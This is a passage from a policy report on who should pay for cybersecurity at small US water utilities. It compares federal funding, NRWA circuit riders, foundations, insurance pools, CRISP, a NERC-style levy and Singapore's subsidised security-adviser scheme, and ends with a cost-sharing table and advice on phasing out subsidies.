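Congress could also require cybersecurity in the infrastructure projects it already funds. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Last Mile Cybersecurity* notes that federal funding bills rarely do this. Setting aside one percent of a $2 million plant upgrade would provide $20,000, which is most of the first-year bill in the table. If the engineer includes a firewall in the upgrade plans, the utility also avoids paying for a separate visit. This would not help utilities that never win a grant or loan.

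A serious objection to federal payment is that taxpayers in a city that raised its utility rates to pay for security would also pay for security in a town that refused to raise its own. The federal government could address this by asking each town for a contribution based on its customers' incomes.

The other objection is that Congress and the administration can change their minds, as they did when MS-ISAC lost its federal funding. *Take Action Now*, an industry notice, warned that the administration's 2026 budget proposed ending the Department of Agriculture's water loans and grants, and its training and technical assistance for rural utilities. These cuts were only proposed, but a town deciding whether to rely on a circuit rider has to consider them. States can replace some of the lost funding, although many have budget problems too.

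### The case for a federal plan

The plan that Franklin Kramer and his co-authors published on 5 October combines stronger defences for large utilities with hands-on help for small ones, and relies on federal support for both. They think the sector is weak because about 80% of water systems lack basic security practices, the Environmental Protection Agency has no clear legal power to impose broad requirements, and most systems are too small to have the money or staff they need. They think the Texas pilot, the federal guidance and a recent Senate bill are well intentioned but leave the underlying causes in place.

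The division between large and small utilities is sensible, because credits don't cover hands-on help and small utilities can't pay for it. However, the paper's estimate that some 45,000 systems serve 3,300 people or fewer may be too high, since others count about that many serving under 10,000.

The Senate bill, from Amy Klobuchar and Adam Schiff, would dedicate $600 million a year to water cybersecurity and set standards that vary by tier. Giving every small community system the first year of help in the table would cost about $1.2 billion, and upkeep would then cost about $230 million a year. If small systems received all the bill's funding, the government could finish the first round in about two years and pay for upkeep afterwards. It would take longer in practice because the money would also have to cover large utilities. The federal budget could still cover the cost, which foundations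 could not.

Jake Braun of the Water Watch Center also thinks the federal government will eventually have to pay, because reaching tens of thousands of utilities would take far more money than the center has. Congress already funds rural water systems through a Farm Bill contract with the National Rural Water Association (NRWA), he said in an interview that Channel Dive published, and "can just change the number."

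Braun's project would probably gain from a larger contract, but he also has direct experience of the costs. He said that connecting utilities to their monitoring services had turned out to be one of the most expensive parts of the work, and he is using volunteers for it. The Farm Bill route also has a practical advantage, because NRWA's field staff already visit these utilities. Congress wouldn't need to create a new agency, and the first extra dollars could pay for someone the operator already knows.

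It also leaves out utilities with no link to NRWA's state affiliates, and short-staffed urban systems. States would have to pay for both groups or find another federal program.

### Philanthropy and insurers

Foundations can pay for things that nobody else will try, and they can accept the risk that a pilot fails. Craig Newmark's money let the Water Watch Center begin within two weeks of the July attacks, while a federal grant would probably have taken months. Braun is testing five firms' services side by side to see which works best.

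Foundations can't cover the running costs. Accenture's foundation plans to spend about $20,000 per utility, and at that rate reaching all 45,500 would cost about $910 million. Cybersecurity Dive called the volunteer project behind the center an effective but limited stopgap. Foundations also tend to move on to new causes, but a utility's controllers need attention every year. Foundation money would do the most good paying for trials like the staggered start described in the last section, since the results could persuade a legislature to fund the service.

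Insurers gain when their customers suffer fewer attacks, and they can set conditions for coverage. An insurer might charge a utility less if none of its controllers can be reached from the internet, or refuse to cover a utility that uses shared passwords. Higher premiums might persuade a town to act even if it ignored a federal advisory.

Insurance might not cover the attack that a small water system has most reason to fear. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London, a major insurance market, has required its cyber policies to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks. An insurer that won't pay for an Iranian attack has less reason to spend money preventing one. And a utility without cyber insurance has no insurer to push it to improve its security.

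Insurance pools are more promising. Many American towns insure themselves through pools that local governments own together, and these pools already send people to inspect playgrounds and fire stations. A pool could add an outside scan and a call to the integrator at little cost, and its members would keep the savings from fewer claims. But the money would come from the same towns, so a pool would spread the cost among them without adding new funding.

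### Programs that already share costs

The electricity sector's Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program (CRISP) is the most relevant example of shared monitoring. A device at the edge of a utility's network sends traffic data to national laboratories, whose experts look for signs of attack and send back warnings. E-ISAC manages the program, and the Department of Energy and industry fund it jointly, according to the department's *Energy Sector Cybersecurity Preparedness*.

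CRISP reached most of the country's electricity customers through a small number of utilities. In 2016, participating utilities paid most of its $8 million budget. Some industry officials told Behr that joining could cost several hundred thousand dollars, and almost as much each year to maintain. Power Magazine later reported that 26 participants served 75% of the country's electricity customers. The department hoped to reach 100 utilities and halve the cost by fiscal year 2021. Ball (2025) told a House committee that participants covered over 90% of customers by December 2025.

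That is a success measured by customers served, but 26 utilities are less than 1% of the roughly 3,000 electric utilities in the country. A small cooperative that couldn't afford several hundred thousand dollars in 2016 would not have benefited from the improvement in the average. Behr reported that the department was working on a cheaper version for smaller utilities, unofficially called CRISP Light. Mark Weatherford, a former Homeland Security official, told him that smaller utilities probably couldn't join until the program became affordable or subsidised.

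Water would be even harder to cover this way. By the count Kramer and his co-authors use, about 450 large and 4,500 medium-sized systems serve most of the population. A program that charged participants their share of the cost would have to recruit thousands of systems to match the coverage CRISP reached with 26 participants, and the 45,000 small systems would still not be covered.

A levy avoids this by charging everyone and spending the money where it is needed. The electricity sector funds its reliability regulator this way. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) and its regional bodies charge the utilities that deliver power, largely in proportion to how much they deliver, and the utilities pass the cost on in their bills. MRO's *Draft 2027 Business Plan and Budget Available for Review and Comment* (2026) proposes collecting $26.7 million for one region, 1.9% more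 than in 2026.

Those who pay a levy still care how much it costs. In July, three groups of publicly owned utilities asked NERC to put affordability first, tie its spending to measurable results, and explain how growth in electricity demand would change what each utility pays (American Public Power Association, 2026). A water levy would face the same demands, and having to show measurable results would improve it.

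American telephone companies have paid a similar levy since the late 1990s. They contribute part of their revenue from interstate and international calls to the Universal Service Fund, which subsidises telephone and internet service for rural areas, poor households, schools, libraries and rural clinics. The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement in 2025. But the revenue subject to the levy is shrinking because people make fewer conventional calls, and the rate rose from about 6% of that revenue in 2000 to more than 35% in 2025. A water levy would have a steadier base because people will keep using water.

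The Federal Communications Commission also set aside $200 million from the fund over three years for schools and libraries to buy firewalls, login protection and monitoring. Applicants asked for about $3.7 billion, more than 18 times the money available. Small organisations clearly want help that pays for services and equipment. Schools had an advantage, though, because many already had staff or consultants who knew how to apply.

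A levy for water could be small. About 300 million Americans get their water from community systems, so $1 per person per year would raise about $300 million. That would cover the yearly upkeep for every small system, with some $70 million left for repairs:

| | People served | Pays in a year | Receives in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 80,000 | $80,000 | Nothing under this levy |
| Town | 3,000 | $3,000 | $5,000 in upkeep |
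| Village | 300 | $300 | $5,000 in upkeep |

The city would object, since it has unchecked pump stations of its own. A fairer levy might return part of the city's payment when a scan finds exposed equipment there. Congress would also have to authorise the charge and name a collector. FDD reports that the water industry has proposed a Water Risk and Resilience Organization to write security requirements for its own members. That body could collect a levy much as NERC does.

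In 2023, Singapore's Cyber Security Agency began a scheme that lets small and medium-sized firms hire an approved consultant as a part-time security chief, with the government paying up to 70% of the cost. The consultant assesses the firm, writes a plan and helps carry it out. Firms can choose a consultant they like, and paying part of the cost gives them a reason to attend the meetings.

An American state could copy the design quickly because it would need only a list of approved advisers and a budget, not a new agency. For small water systems, the state would have to set the operator's share of the cost by number of customers, since 30% may be too much for a system with 29 connections. It would also have to approve advisers who know industrial equipment.

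### Dividing the bill

These arguments suggest dividing the costs by item, because each payer has good reason to cover only some of them.

| Item | Best payer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model use | AI developers | Costs them less than anyone else |
| Checking findings | AI developers, in cash | Their models create much of the work |
| Patches and warnings to customers | Equipment makers | One update serves every customer |
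| Delivery | Federal government, through NRWA and state associations | Circuit riders already visit |
| Ordinary repairs | The utility's customers, up to a limit per connection, then the state | Customers benefit, but small systems can't share a fixed cost |
| Replacement equipment | State loans and grants, and data centres where they buy water | Large one-off costs suit loans |
| Monitoring and upkeep | A levy or a federal appropriation | The cost comes back every year |

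The weakest part of this arrangement is that a dozen parties must agree. If no one pays for a utility's repair, checking its findings does not make it safer. A state could reduce the risk by paying the integrator first and collecting from the others afterwards.

### When a subsidy ends

The Texas pilot, the MS-ISAC pilot and OpenAI's subsidised credits are all likely to end in February and March 2027. A Texas town that used all three could lose most of its free help within a few weeks, probably in the middle of a budget year.

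How much the town loses depends on what the subsidy bought:

| Bought with the subsidy | A year after the subsidy ends |
|---|---|
| A controller taken off the public internet | Still off, unless someone reconnects it |
| A new controller | Still working, with updates from its maker |
| An equipment list | Wrong for any site that has changed |
| Monitoring | Stopped on the last day |
| A model account | Closed, or charged at the full price |

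A program with six months of money should spend it on disconnecting and replacing equipment, and leave monitoring to a funder that can keep paying for it. OpenAI's credits are poorly suited to equipment work because they can only buy a service that ends when the credits run out. They could still pay for a one-time check of a utility's settings if someone else paid for the repairs.

Where a program offers monitoring, it can reduce its support in steps. Suppose a foundation has $10 million and a year of full service costs $10,000 per utility. It could serve 1,000 utilities for one year and then stop. Or it could pay the full cost in the first year, 75% in the second, half in the third and a quarter in the fourth. At $25,000 per utility over the four years, it could serve 400. The utilities would learn each year whether they could afford a larger share, and those that couldn't would have time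 to look for a grant. Fewer utilities would get help at the start, but more would probably still have monitoring in the fifth year.

The town also needs to know well in advance when the subsidy will end. The 90 days' notice in the earlier sample agreement is enough time to change suppliers, but too short for a council that sets its budget once a year. The helper should therefore give 12 months' notice before a subsidy ends. It should also tell the council what the service would cost without the subsidy before the town accepts it for free.
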